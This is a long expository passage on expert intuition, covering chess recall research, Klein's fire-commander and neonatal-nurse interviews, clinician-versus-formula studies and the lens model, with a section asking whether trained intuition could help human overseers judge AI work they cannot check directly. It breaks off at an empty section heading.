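# Expert intuition without explicit understanding

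## What expert intuition is and why overseers of AI might need it

Expert intuition is the ability of some experienced people to judge a situation well without being able to say how they do it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in chess players and later in clinicians, firefighters and others, and have long disagreed about how far to trust it. Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a clear example. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how they knew. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that closer questioning about particular infants brought out a range of signs, some of them absent from the medical literature of the time. The nurses had been responding to real signs of infection, but until then they could not have taught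 a new colleague to spot them.

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the evidence or steps that led to it. It may be right or wrong, so a gambler's hunch about the next card and a nurse's hunch about an infant both count. A cue is any feature of a situation that a judge responds to, knowingly or not. Feedback is information a judge receives about whether an earlier judgment was right, which the nurses got from the blood test. A judgment is articulable when the judge can state the grounds for it well enough for someone else to check or use them.

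Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person cannot fully state. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming. He could say that he knew how to do both, but not how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He argued that people can say what they know when they attend to it directly, but are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of what they know only by relying on it while attending to something else, as a reader relies on letters while following a story. He summarized the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". The case of the nurses suggests that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, since a good interviewer drew out part of what they could not volunteer. It is unclear whether this is true of all tacit knowledge, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from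 a description of balance.

### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who built computer models of thinking, proposed a mechanism for expert intuition in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992). He imagined a cook whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rules and goes by experience. On Simon's account, something in the situation serves as a cue that gives her access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he concluded. Similarly, someone who meets a friend in the street immediately recalls what they know about the friend, yet could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to recognize it.

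Simon modelled recognition with if-then rules, which computer scientists call productions. When the "if" side of a rule matches what a person sees or has in mind, the "then" side follows. A doctor notices certain symptoms and a diagnosis comes to mind. The diagnosis then matches the "if" side of another rule, which brings up the likely course of the disease and its treatments. The expert's knowledge works like an encyclopedia with a very good index. The expert has access only to the results of the matching, which is why the cook can give the answer but can't explain it.

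If this is right, an intuition can be no better than the past cases it draws on and the cues that bring them to mind. A false match can also feel the same as a true one, as when someone waves at a stranger they are sure is a friend. Kahneman and Klein therefore put little weight on how sure an expert feels, and ask whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities.

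Simon saw no conflict between intuition and analysis. A chess master calculates a lot in a tournament, but when playing several weaker opponents at once, the same master moves quickly, hardly calculates, and plays only a little worse. Simon gave no figures for how much worse, but by then he could draw on decades of research into what chess players see.

### What chess players see

Chess suits this research because every player has a public rating based on wins and losses. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong player, asked players to think aloud while they chose a move (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). Masters knew almost at once where to look, though they did not necessarily look further ahead than weaker players. On one test position, all five players from the class below master missed the core of the problem entirely.

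To find out whether the difference lay in perception, de Groot ran an experiment in 1944 with four players, one from each of four classes. He showed them positions from obscure master games for between two and fifteen seconds and had them reproduce the board from memory. Max Euwe, a former world champion, earned 93 percent of the available points over fourteen positions. De Groot, who took part himself as a "weak representative" of the masters, also earned 93 percent. A former champion of Utrecht earned 68 percent and a weaker player 51, although these two had slightly longer to look at some of the boards. After seeing one position for five seconds, Euwe reported an "awfully rotten position" under strong attack, noticed that Black had two extra pieces in compensation, and placed all 22 pieces correctly. When the experimenter asked whether the position was of a certain type, Euwe said no,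 though he admitted feeling familiar with situations of that sort.

De Groot tested only one player per class, including himself, which is a small sample. He knew this, and relied on the size of the gap between masters and non-masters.

De Groot was also stricter than most writers about what should count as intuition. He called a player's choice of method intuitive only if the player could not name a learned rule behind it, recall an earlier game it came from or fully justify it from the board, and the choice was still too good to put down to luck or taste. Checking that last condition requires counting how many of the player's decisions were right over a long run. He also noticed that some of what a master does without thinking began as an explicit rule that practice made automatic, while some of it may never have been in words at all. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision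 Making*, illustrate the more familiar route, from explicit rule to automatic skill, with driving. A learner follows spoken instructions about the blind spot, and after thousands of hours checks it without deliberation and has trouble breaking the skill into steps for a beginner. The driver can still find the missing rule in a manual, which isn't possible for a skill that was never put into words.

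Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the recall test with a control that earlier researchers had used but never reported in detail, in which the pieces were scattered at random. They tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After seeing a middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed roughly sixteen correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from familiarity with the way pieces stand in actual games, not from a better memory in general. Consistent with this, the master placed pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and the pieces within a burst tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. Chase and Simon took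 each burst to be a "chunk", a familiar group that the player stores and retrieves as a unit. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three stock types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its guard.

Kahneman and Klein say that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, the usual figure, which they credit to Chase and Simon, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them. Nobody has counted the patterns, and Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, describe 50,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding had objected that one could halve the estimate by assuming that a single pattern serves for both White and Black, and cut it further by counting a group of pieces as the same pattern wherever it stands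 on the board.

Gobet and Simon responded by testing recall of mirror-image positions. Reflecting a position from left to right preserves every attack and defence but puts the pieces on unaccustomed squares, so if players stored only the relations between pieces, recall should not suffer. But recall fell both in 25 human players and in a computer simulation, where it dropped from about 65 percent to 53. Players seem to store patterns together with the squares they occupy, which favours the larger estimate of how many patterns they store. Still, recall in the simulation rose only with the logarithm of the number of stored patterns. A player with twice as many patterns would remember only slightly more, so recall scores cannot determine the number closely, and the evidence supports an estimate only about as precise as "tens of thousands".

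The random-board result has also needed some correction. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields, and found that experts still recalled scrambled material better than less skilled people. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for weak results that probably went unpublished. The original study had too few players, only three, to reveal it. This advantage supports the recognition account, because a scrambled board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and whoever knows the most groups will spot the most of them.

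A larger reservation is that these experiments test memory of the board rather than the ability to choose good moves. Larrick and Feiler treat the master's recall as a by-product of a more useful grasp of how games unfold. It is reasonable to infer from the think-aloud studies that the same patterns also bring good moves to mind, but the recall scores do not establish this.

### Being right, knowing the odds and saying why

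Arguments about intuition tend to conflate being right, knowing how likely one is to be right, and being able to say why. A person can have one of these without the others. The nurses were right but at first could not explain why. Larrick and Feiler give the opposite example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars but whose predictions are unrelated to events. A person who guesses coin tosses with 50 percent confidence each time knows the odds exactly but has no skill at prediction.

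Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that turn out right. If a well-calibrated judge rates 100 answers as 80 percent likely to be sound, about 80 of them should be sound. People are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. According to Larrick and Feiler, predictions made with 90 percent confidence typically come true about 70 percent of the time.

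Discrimination is the ability to tell true cases from false ones, and good calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose an AI system has produced 1,000 answers, of which 800 are sound and 200 are flawed. A reviewer who knows only that base rate can give every answer an 80 percent chance of being sound and be perfectly calibrated. But because the ratings are all the same, they don't help find the flawed answers. Given one sound answer and one flawed one, the reviewer could only guess which was which.

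A reviewer with good intuition for the work might instead write "95 percent" on 700 of the answers and "45 percent" on the other 300. If 665 of the 700 and 135 of the 300 are sound, this reviewer is also perfectly calibrated. But 165 of the 200 flawed answers are now in the smaller group, where someone can look for them.

Psychologists often express discrimination as d-prime. Say the sharp-eyed reviewer accepts the larger pile and rejects the smaller. That means accepting 83 percent of the sound answers (665 of 800) and, by mistake, 17.5 percent of the flawed ones (35 of 200). Converting each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, written z, and subtracting gives

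d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.175) ≈ 0.96 + 0.93 ≈ 1.9.

For the reviewer who writes "80 percent" every time, d-prime is zero.

If the sharp-eyed reviewer had written "99 percent" and "90 percent" on the same two piles, calibration would have been poor but discrimination just as good. Anyone with a record of outcomes could fix the calibration by reading each "90" as "45". But if a reviewer gives every answer the same number, a record of outcomes can't turn those numbers into a way to tell sound answers from flawed ones. Calibration can also get worse when the AI system changes. If only half the system's answers are now sound, and the reviewer sorts sound from flawed as well as before, only about 83 percent of the answers marked "95 percent" will be sound. Judging them may feel no different to the reviewer.

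### The oversight question

AI systems now produce proofs, code and research that few people can follow step by step, and somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the results. An overseer is a person responsible for judging whether an AI system's work is sound and for stopping or correcting the system. Superhuman reasoning is reasoning that reaches correct results by steps the best human experts could not produce or readily follow. An overseer cannot check such reasoning line by line, as a referee checks a colleague's paper. A machine can check some work, such as a proof in a formal language, although a person must still judge whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. Much other work has no such check. Could a trained sense of what is sound, like the one the nurses had about infants, help an overseer judge that work?

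Simon's account gives some reason to think so, because people can recognise that something is wrong without being able to produce it or explain it. Workers who sort day-old chicks by sex rely on much the same skill. But recognition requires a large stock of past cases with known outcomes and cues whose meaning stays the same, and an overseer may have neither. The chess master whom Chase and Simon tested placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly on puzzle positions from master games. On an earlier set, which included weaker players' games and positions in the middle of an exchange, he placed 62 percent correctly and complained that some of the boards looked "unreasonable". Superhuman work might look unreasonable to every human expert and still be correct, or it might look ordinary because the system learned from human examples and still be wrong.

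Philosophers disagree over whether an overseer who was reliably right but could give no reasons would understand the work at all. A more immediate problem is persuading other people. If an overseer feels that a piece of research is unsound but cannot say where, almost the only argument for holding it back is a record of how often such feelings have been right before.

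## Interviews with fire commanders and nurses

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein began a study, funded by the US Army, of how experienced people make decisions when they have almost no time. His team chose fire officers, who often have to act within seconds when lives are at risk. According to the standard theory of the day, a decision maker lists the options, scores each one on every relevant criterion and picks the one with the highest total. The team thought commanders were unlikely to do this at a fire and guessed that they weighed only two options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) recall in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that they considered this hypothesis radical. It was too conservative, because the commanders usually reported having only one option in mind.

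### How the interviews worked

The team interviewed 26 officers from seven fire departments. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. Each described an incident that was unusual or hard to command. A few described more than one, so the 29 interviews covered 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak.

An interview took about two hours. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then went back over it to build a timeline. At each important point, the interviewer asked what the officer had seen and heard, what the goal was, what other options had come up, and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. The procedure became known as the critical decision method. It belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques for finding out what people notice and think as they work.

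Many of the officers did not believe they had made any decisions. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes one who insisted on this and then recounted a fairly conventional house fire. Klein asked why he had taken the hoses inside instead of working from the street. The officer said he obviously had to, because water from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken into account the type of fire, the structure of the house and the distance to its neighbours, but had never felt that he was choosing between options.

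The researchers therefore had to identify the decisions themselves. They counted a "decision point" wherever the officer could have done something else, even if the officer had not thought of it. If the officer could name no alternative, the interviewer asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, and sometimes suggested an option. Klein and colleagues call this part of the analysis "largely inferential".

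The interviews with fire officers yielded 156 decision points, and the officers estimated that they took less than a minute to decide at 132 of them. At 127 (81 percent), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. At 18 (just under 12 percent), the officer compared options, usually on a single consideration such as speed or safety. At the remaining 11, the officer had to devise something new.

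Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one disaster, a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week. The local crews had never seen anything like it. They argued for two days about what to do and took the third day off to plan. "Our heads were like stone," their commander said. They brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and who saw at once what was needed. The crews seem to have deliberated for so long because they lacked experience with such fires, although they were also deciding as a group, which requires people to compare options aloud.

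The 81 percent figure depends on how the researchers counted decision points. They included points where only a novice would consider an alternative, and at those points the expert compares nothing. The officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 points, and they compared options at more than half of those. So the study shows that experienced commanders seldom think of a second option, but not that they avoid comparing options when they have two.

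The study also included no formal test of whether two people coding the same interview separately would agree. However, the interviewers probed first for deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when they could not get one, so an officer who wanted to please them would have reported more comparisons. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) summarizes further studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, wildland firefighters and others, in which experienced people made between 50 and 95 percent of their decisions by recognition.

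### The recognition-primed decision model

The team built the recognition-primed decision model from the interviews. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks of one action and tests it by imagining it carried out. If the action seems to work, the expert goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the expert tries to repair it, and moves on to the next most typical action only if that fails. The expert is looking for an action that will work in time, not necessarily the best one. In later versions of the model, Klein distinguished three cases of increasing difficulty.

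The easiest case is a simple match, where the expert recognises the situation and so knows what to expect next, which cues to watch, which goals are realistic and what to do. The officer who "obviously" had to take his hoses indoors was in this position.

Decisions are harder when the situation is unclear or something violates the expert's expectations. The expert then has to diagnose the situation, often by constructing a story that would account for all the evidence. The expert may compare competing stories, but these are explanations rather than possible actions. In one of the 1985 interviews, a captain described leading a crew into a house and spraying the flames they could see. The room stayed intensely hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement, which nobody had suspected. The captain attributed his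 order to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he was responding to a mismatch, since in the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together. He could tell that the usual story was wrong before he had a correct one.

In the third case, the expert understands the situation but is unsure of the action, and imagines carrying it out first. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a rescue from a highway overpass. A woman had fallen onto the metal supports of a road sign and lay across them face down, barely conscious, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The lieutenant in charge had to secure her before she slipped.

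He thought first of the standard harness. It fastens at the front, and when he imagined turning her over to put it on, he saw that the move would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected it and thought of the usual second choice, a strap that loops around the body, but that also attached from the front. He looked for another way to use the strap and found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to their ladders. It had a single buckle and could go on from behind, so he called for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

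But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman, who was slender and completely limp, slid through it. She fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder just below. The lieutenant realised afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists, but ropes had gone out of fashion as rescue tools and he had not thought of it. He had imagined how each device would go on but not whether this one would hold her, and mental simulation can expose only the faults that the expert thinks to imagine.

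Klein expects recognition to suit experienced people working under time pressure, with shifting conditions and vague goals. Comparing options makes more sense for people who lack experience, who need the best answer and not just a workable one, or who must justify their choice to others. People who oversee AI systems may well be in this second group.

### Is the first idea a good one?

The model depends on the claim that the first option an expert thinks of is usually workable. The fireground interviews could not test this, because nobody scored the commanders' decisions. In 1995, Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok tested it in chess. They gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned while thinking aloud. Grandmasters had already analysed the games and awarded points to the moves they considered playable. Klein reports that only 20 of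 the 124 legal moves had earned points, about one in six. Of the 64 first moves the players mentioned, 41 had earned points, or nearly two in three.

This is much better than picking legal moves at random, but almost anyone who knows the game could do better than that. It also means that more than a third of the first moves were ones the grandmasters would not have played. Comparing a player's first idea with the same player's later ones is a more demanding test.

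Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, made that comparison with 92 players. They were repeating an experiment with 34 players, some of them grandmasters, in which the quality of moves fell from the first idea to the second and again to the third. The new group was weaker on average. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates and four minutes to settle on the best. Experts rated the first moves slightly higher than the later ones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.16). The players kept their first move only 37 percent of the time.

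Raab and colleagues conclude that a first idea is reliably better than later ones only at higher levels of skill. That fits Klein's model, which is about experts, and would mean that people with moderate experience have less reason to trust their first idea. The evidence is still limited, because both experiments used the same four positions, and finding a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another does not establish that the groups differ.

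### What the nurses could say when asked differently

The neonatal nurses who sensed infection before the blood tests came back took part in similar research. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied 22 of them, with an average of 13 years' experience. Kahneman and Klein add that some of the signs the nurses described when questioned were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used the results to design a training programme for new nurses.

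*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) shows in more detail how such interviews turn hunches into something teachable. Militello studied necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of the bowel in premature infants and kills 20 to 40 percent of those who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for signs of an immature digestive system, and nearly all of them also occur in healthy recoveries. Nursing textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late.

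Militello interviewed 14 experienced nurses and five with less experience, at three hospitals. She asked each for a case in which the nurse had suspected the disease and been right, then for one in which the suspicion was wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed it. From their accounts she drew up a simple scheme:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling abdomen or undigested food in the stomach, make a nurse watch for more.
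- Two or more of these together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, lead the nurse to call a doctor, who may stop feeding.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, calls for a doctor immediately.

An expert who "cannot say" how a judgment arises may therefore just have been asked the wrong kind of question. Experts may never have formed the theory they would need to answer a general question such as "how do you know?", but they need only their memories to answer questions about one infant or one fire. Such an interview is worth trying for anyone who has to rely on an expert's hunches, before concluding that the knowledge cannot be put into words.

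Interviews do not always get experts to put their cues into words. In a fire at a plastics factory, the commander could state one of his cues precisely, that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the source of the fire. He also ordered his crew off the roof because it felt spongy. Klein and colleagues found no way to describe that feeling, since every roof feels spongy to a beginner. People learn the difference by walking on both spongy and firm roofs.

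Militello found few differences between the experienced nurses and the novices. She attributes this to the novices' experience, since all had worked as nurses for at least two years, which may be enough to learn the strategies. The interviews may also have captured what most nurses on such a ward know and missed whatever makes the best ones better. Testing whether the scheme helped new nurses catch the disease sooner would have helped settle this.

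### Memory, reputation and missing scores

All of these studies rely on people's memories. Of the 32 fireground incidents, 19 had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old. The captain's story of the collapsing floor was ten years old, and the 1988 report gives two versions of it. In the main text, the crew is already outside when the floor collapses. In the longer account at the back, the captain is still indoors, checking on a man the crew believed missing, and escapes through a window.

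The longer account also quotes him naming the cues behind his "sixth sense": "The quietness got me." The quiet may have prompted his order, or he may have worked out its importance later, once he knew about the basement. It is hard to tell which from an interview, and people in earlier laboratory experiments had given mistaken accounts of why they acted as they did. Klein and colleagues accepted this difficulty and offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

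A more serious gap concerns accuracy. The fire officers qualified as experts by rank and years of service, and some departments chose which officers the team could interview. Managers nominated the experienced nurses in Militello's study. Klein and colleagues state that they were studying how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly, and they noticed errors of judgment in some incidents. Klein later argued that where a task has no right answer, researchers can treat the experts' own strategies as the standard. That may be reasonable for designing a training course, but it prevents researchers from discovering that the experts are wrong.

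Klein separately examined 25 decisions labelled as poor. Most resulted from lack of experience, and a smaller number from missing information. In the rest, the decision maker had all the evidence but explained away each warning sign and kept the mistaken view. Someone doing this may feel as certain as an expert who has recognised the situation correctly, which is why Kahneman and Klein put little weight on feelings of certainty. A nurse who remembers one infection caught early may also have had ten suspicions that turned out to be wrong. Militello asked about such false alarms, but she collected only examples, so her interviews cannot show how often the nurses were right.

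## Expert judgments compared with what later happened

To find out how often experts are right, researchers have to record the experts' judgments before anyone knows the outcomes, and then score all of them. Psychologists began doing this with clinicians decades before Klein interviewed fire officers, and their results were much less favorable to the experts than his.

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the judgments of professionals, usually clinical psychologists, with forecasts of the same outcomes from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success, relapse and violence. Each formula combined a few facts about the case. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

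A review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 comparisons between clinicians and formulas, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Clinicians therefore did at least as well as the formula about half the time. But when the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable in practice because it costs less to use and anyone can check how it reached its answer.

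### Replacing clinicians with models of themselves

An ordinary prediction formula requires past cases with known outcomes. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether statistics could improve a clinician's judgments without them. He proposed taking the clinician's own judgments on many cases, finding the weights that best reproduce them from the test scores, and then using those weights in the clinician's place. Although the weights come entirely from the clinician, the model could be more accurate because it always gives the same answer for the same case. Clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, and may judge the same case differently on different days.

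Goldberg tried this on data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The data were results from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, for 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Without seeing the diagnoses, 29 clinical psychologists rated each patient's scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

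| Source of the ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Formula adding three test scales and subtracting two | 0.44 |
| Best possible weighting of all 11 scales | 0.46 |

If the ratings follow bell curves, an accuracy of 0.28 corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.6. Given one psychotic and one neurotic patient, the typical clinician would rate the psychotic patient higher about two times in three, and the five-scale formula would do so about three times in four.

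Kahneman and Klein call the models' success dramatic evidence of how inconsistent people are. It is striking that the models were more accurate than the clinicians on average, and this held when Goldberg built the models on some patients and tested them on others. But the average gain was only 0.03, and in two of the seven groups of patients the typical model was slightly less accurate than the typical clinician. Averaging the 29 clinicians' judgments improved accuracy more than modelling each clinician separately, because their random errors partly cancelled out. A model of that average was no more accurate than the average itself, which makes sense if the models work mainly by removing random error.

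The diagnoses used as the outcome were themselves professional judgments, and at some hospitals the people who made them may have seen the questionnaire results. Goldberg marked only three of the seven groups as free of this contamination, and in those groups the typical clinician's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.20.

### The lens model

Goldberg's analysis is based on the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People usually can't directly observe what they want to judge, so they have to view it through cues, as if through a lens. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives the example of pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides. The cues were nine features of the slide, and the outcome was how many months the patient lived.

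The researcher finds two weighted sums of the same cues. One predicts the outcome as well as possible, and the other predicts the judge's ratings as well as possible. The judge's accuracy is then

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

where

- **accuracy** is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes;
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them, and measures how predictable the environment is from these cues;
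- **Rs** is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them, and measures how consistently the judge applies one set of weights;
- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and measures how well the judge's weights match the ones that work;
- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something useful that the sums omit, such as a cue nobody listed or a telling combination of cues.

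Suppose a judge has good weights (G = 0.9) but applies them unevenly (Rs = 0.7), works in a fairly predictable environment (Re = 0.8), and knows nothing beyond the listed cues (C = 0). The second term is zero, so the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A model of this judge applies the same weights with perfect consistency (Rs = 1), so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

If the environment is much less predictable, with Re = 0.3, the same judge's accuracy falls to 0.19. Even a judge with perfect weights and consistency would reach only 0.30. Practice can improve G and Rs but not Re, which depends on the environment and the cues.

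A judge can exceed this limit only through C. If the first judge also noticed a valid cue that was not on the list, so that C = 0.5, accuracy with Re = 0.3 would be 0.53. A model of that judge would have an accuracy of only 0.27, because it would omit the most valuable part of the judge's knowledge. Neonatal nurses who respond to signs missing from the textbooks might fit this pattern if a researcher listed only the textbook signs. A low Re may therefore mean that the outcome is unpredictable, or only that the researcher chose the wrong cues.

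For Goldberg's typical clinician, Re was 0.46, G was 0.68, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is therefore 0.24 and the second about 0.05. The clinicians knew a little that the weighted sums missed, but this made up for only part of what they lost through inconsistency. The biggest limit on their accuracy was that the eleven questionnaire scales do not predict the diagnosis very well, however someone combines them.

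### How large the gain usually is

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, covers 249 tasks. Across the 259 tasks, average accuracy was 0.55, and models of the judges would have averaged 0.64. These figures are much higher than Goldberg's, partly because the tasks were more predictable, with an average Re of 0.79. About four in five of the tasks were laboratory experiments, most with only two or three cues.

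Experts in these studies were no more accurate than novices. Their tasks were somewhat less predictable, but the difference in accuracy was still not significant after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this. However, the adjustment also held constant C, which would reflect an expert's extra knowledge. C averaged 0.17 in the tasks with experts and 0.03 in the tasks with novices, so the experts do seem to have known things that the researchers had not listed.

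The models' advantage shrinks in more realistic studies. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out experiments in which people learned the task as they went. They list 39 comparisons from medicine, business, education and psychology. The median gain from replacing the judge with a model is 0.04, and in ten comparisons the judge was more accurate. They found no clear sign that the gain depends on whether the judge is an expert or a novice.

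Formulas based on real outcomes usually predict better than formulas based on an expert's judgments, and their weights don't need to be precise. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that formulas that give every cue the same weight also predict numerical outcomes, such as a graduate student's grades, better than clinical intuition does. Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right cues and adding them up the same way each time.

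Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that experts are inept. No study in Meehl's tradition found clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that a formula used. People generally find such cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback. Formulas are most useful when the cues are weak, because statistics can detect faint regularities and a formula applies them every time. They also help in very predictable settings, where occasional lapses of attention are the main source of human error. But a formula requires knowledge of which variables matter, a measurable outcome, a large set of similar cases, and conditions that are expected to stay much the same. Goldberg thought experts should discover new cues and let a formula combine the cues.

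### Which experts predict well

Averages hide very large differences between tasks. These results come from the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected:

| Judges | What they judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising pages sold by *Time* magazine | 0.75 |
| 20 teachers | Kindergarten children's reading comprehension at the end of the year | 0.56 |
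| 43 bank loan officers | Which large companies went bankrupt | 0.51 |
| 6 polygraph interpreters | Who had committed a theft | 0.23 |
| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.12 |
| 3 pathologists | Months survived with Hodgkin's disease | 0.00 |
| 18 psychologists and case managers | Violence by prison inmates in their first six months | −0.01 |

Several of these groups are very small, and three pathologists are too few to represent the profession. Pathologists normally identify Hodgkin's disease from a slide, but these three were estimating how long the patient would live, and the slide may not contain enough information to predict that.

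The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found evidence of skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He argued in *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) that the task explains much of the difference. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was available and the thing they judged did not change.

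This also helps explain why researchers had disagreed about experts in general. Those who studied decisions had generalised mostly from experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had generalised from experts in stable fields, such as physics.

In work published in 2005, the political scientist Philip Tetlock extended the scoring to experts on politics and economics. He collected their long-term forecasts and compared them with what happened. The experts were highly educated and experienced, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, and say that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but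 nobody could say how.

That is plausible for the distant future, but a tie between experts and newspaper readers does not prove it. The same tie would appear if political events were somewhat predictable but the experts had never received the feedback they needed to learn to predict them. Share prices are a separate case, because if public information could predict a price rise, traders would already have bought the share and raised the price. No similar argument applies to elections or wars.

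### The conditions Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman had come to the subject through Meehl's book and Klein through the fire commanders, and both expected to disagree. After several years of discussion, they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

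An environment can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards and the other players' behaviour provide enough information for skilled players to win over time.

Either condition can fail separately. Stock-picking fails the first. Fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding fails the second. There are probably signs that the building will collapse, but no firefighter has been through enough such fires to learn them.

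Experience can make judgment worse in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called "wicked" environments, where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of those he suspected did fall ill because he had infected them.

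This physician would have looked gifted if someone had compared his judgments with outcomes. To expose the error, someone would have had to keep him away from some of the patients he suspected and see whether they still fell ill. Admissions officers face a milder version of this problem because they see how accepted students do but never learn how rejected students would have done.

People in a wicked or unpredictable environment may not realise that their judgments are unreliable. In the 1950s, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could tell how well he would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident about the next candidates. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion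 of validity.

The two authors agree that no inner sign distinguishes a skilled intuition from an unskilled one, so they give little weight to how sure an expert feels. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence forms a coherent story, and weak, repetitive evidence can form a very coherent one. Later experiments have tested how closely confidence tracks accuracy.

### Skill in part of a job

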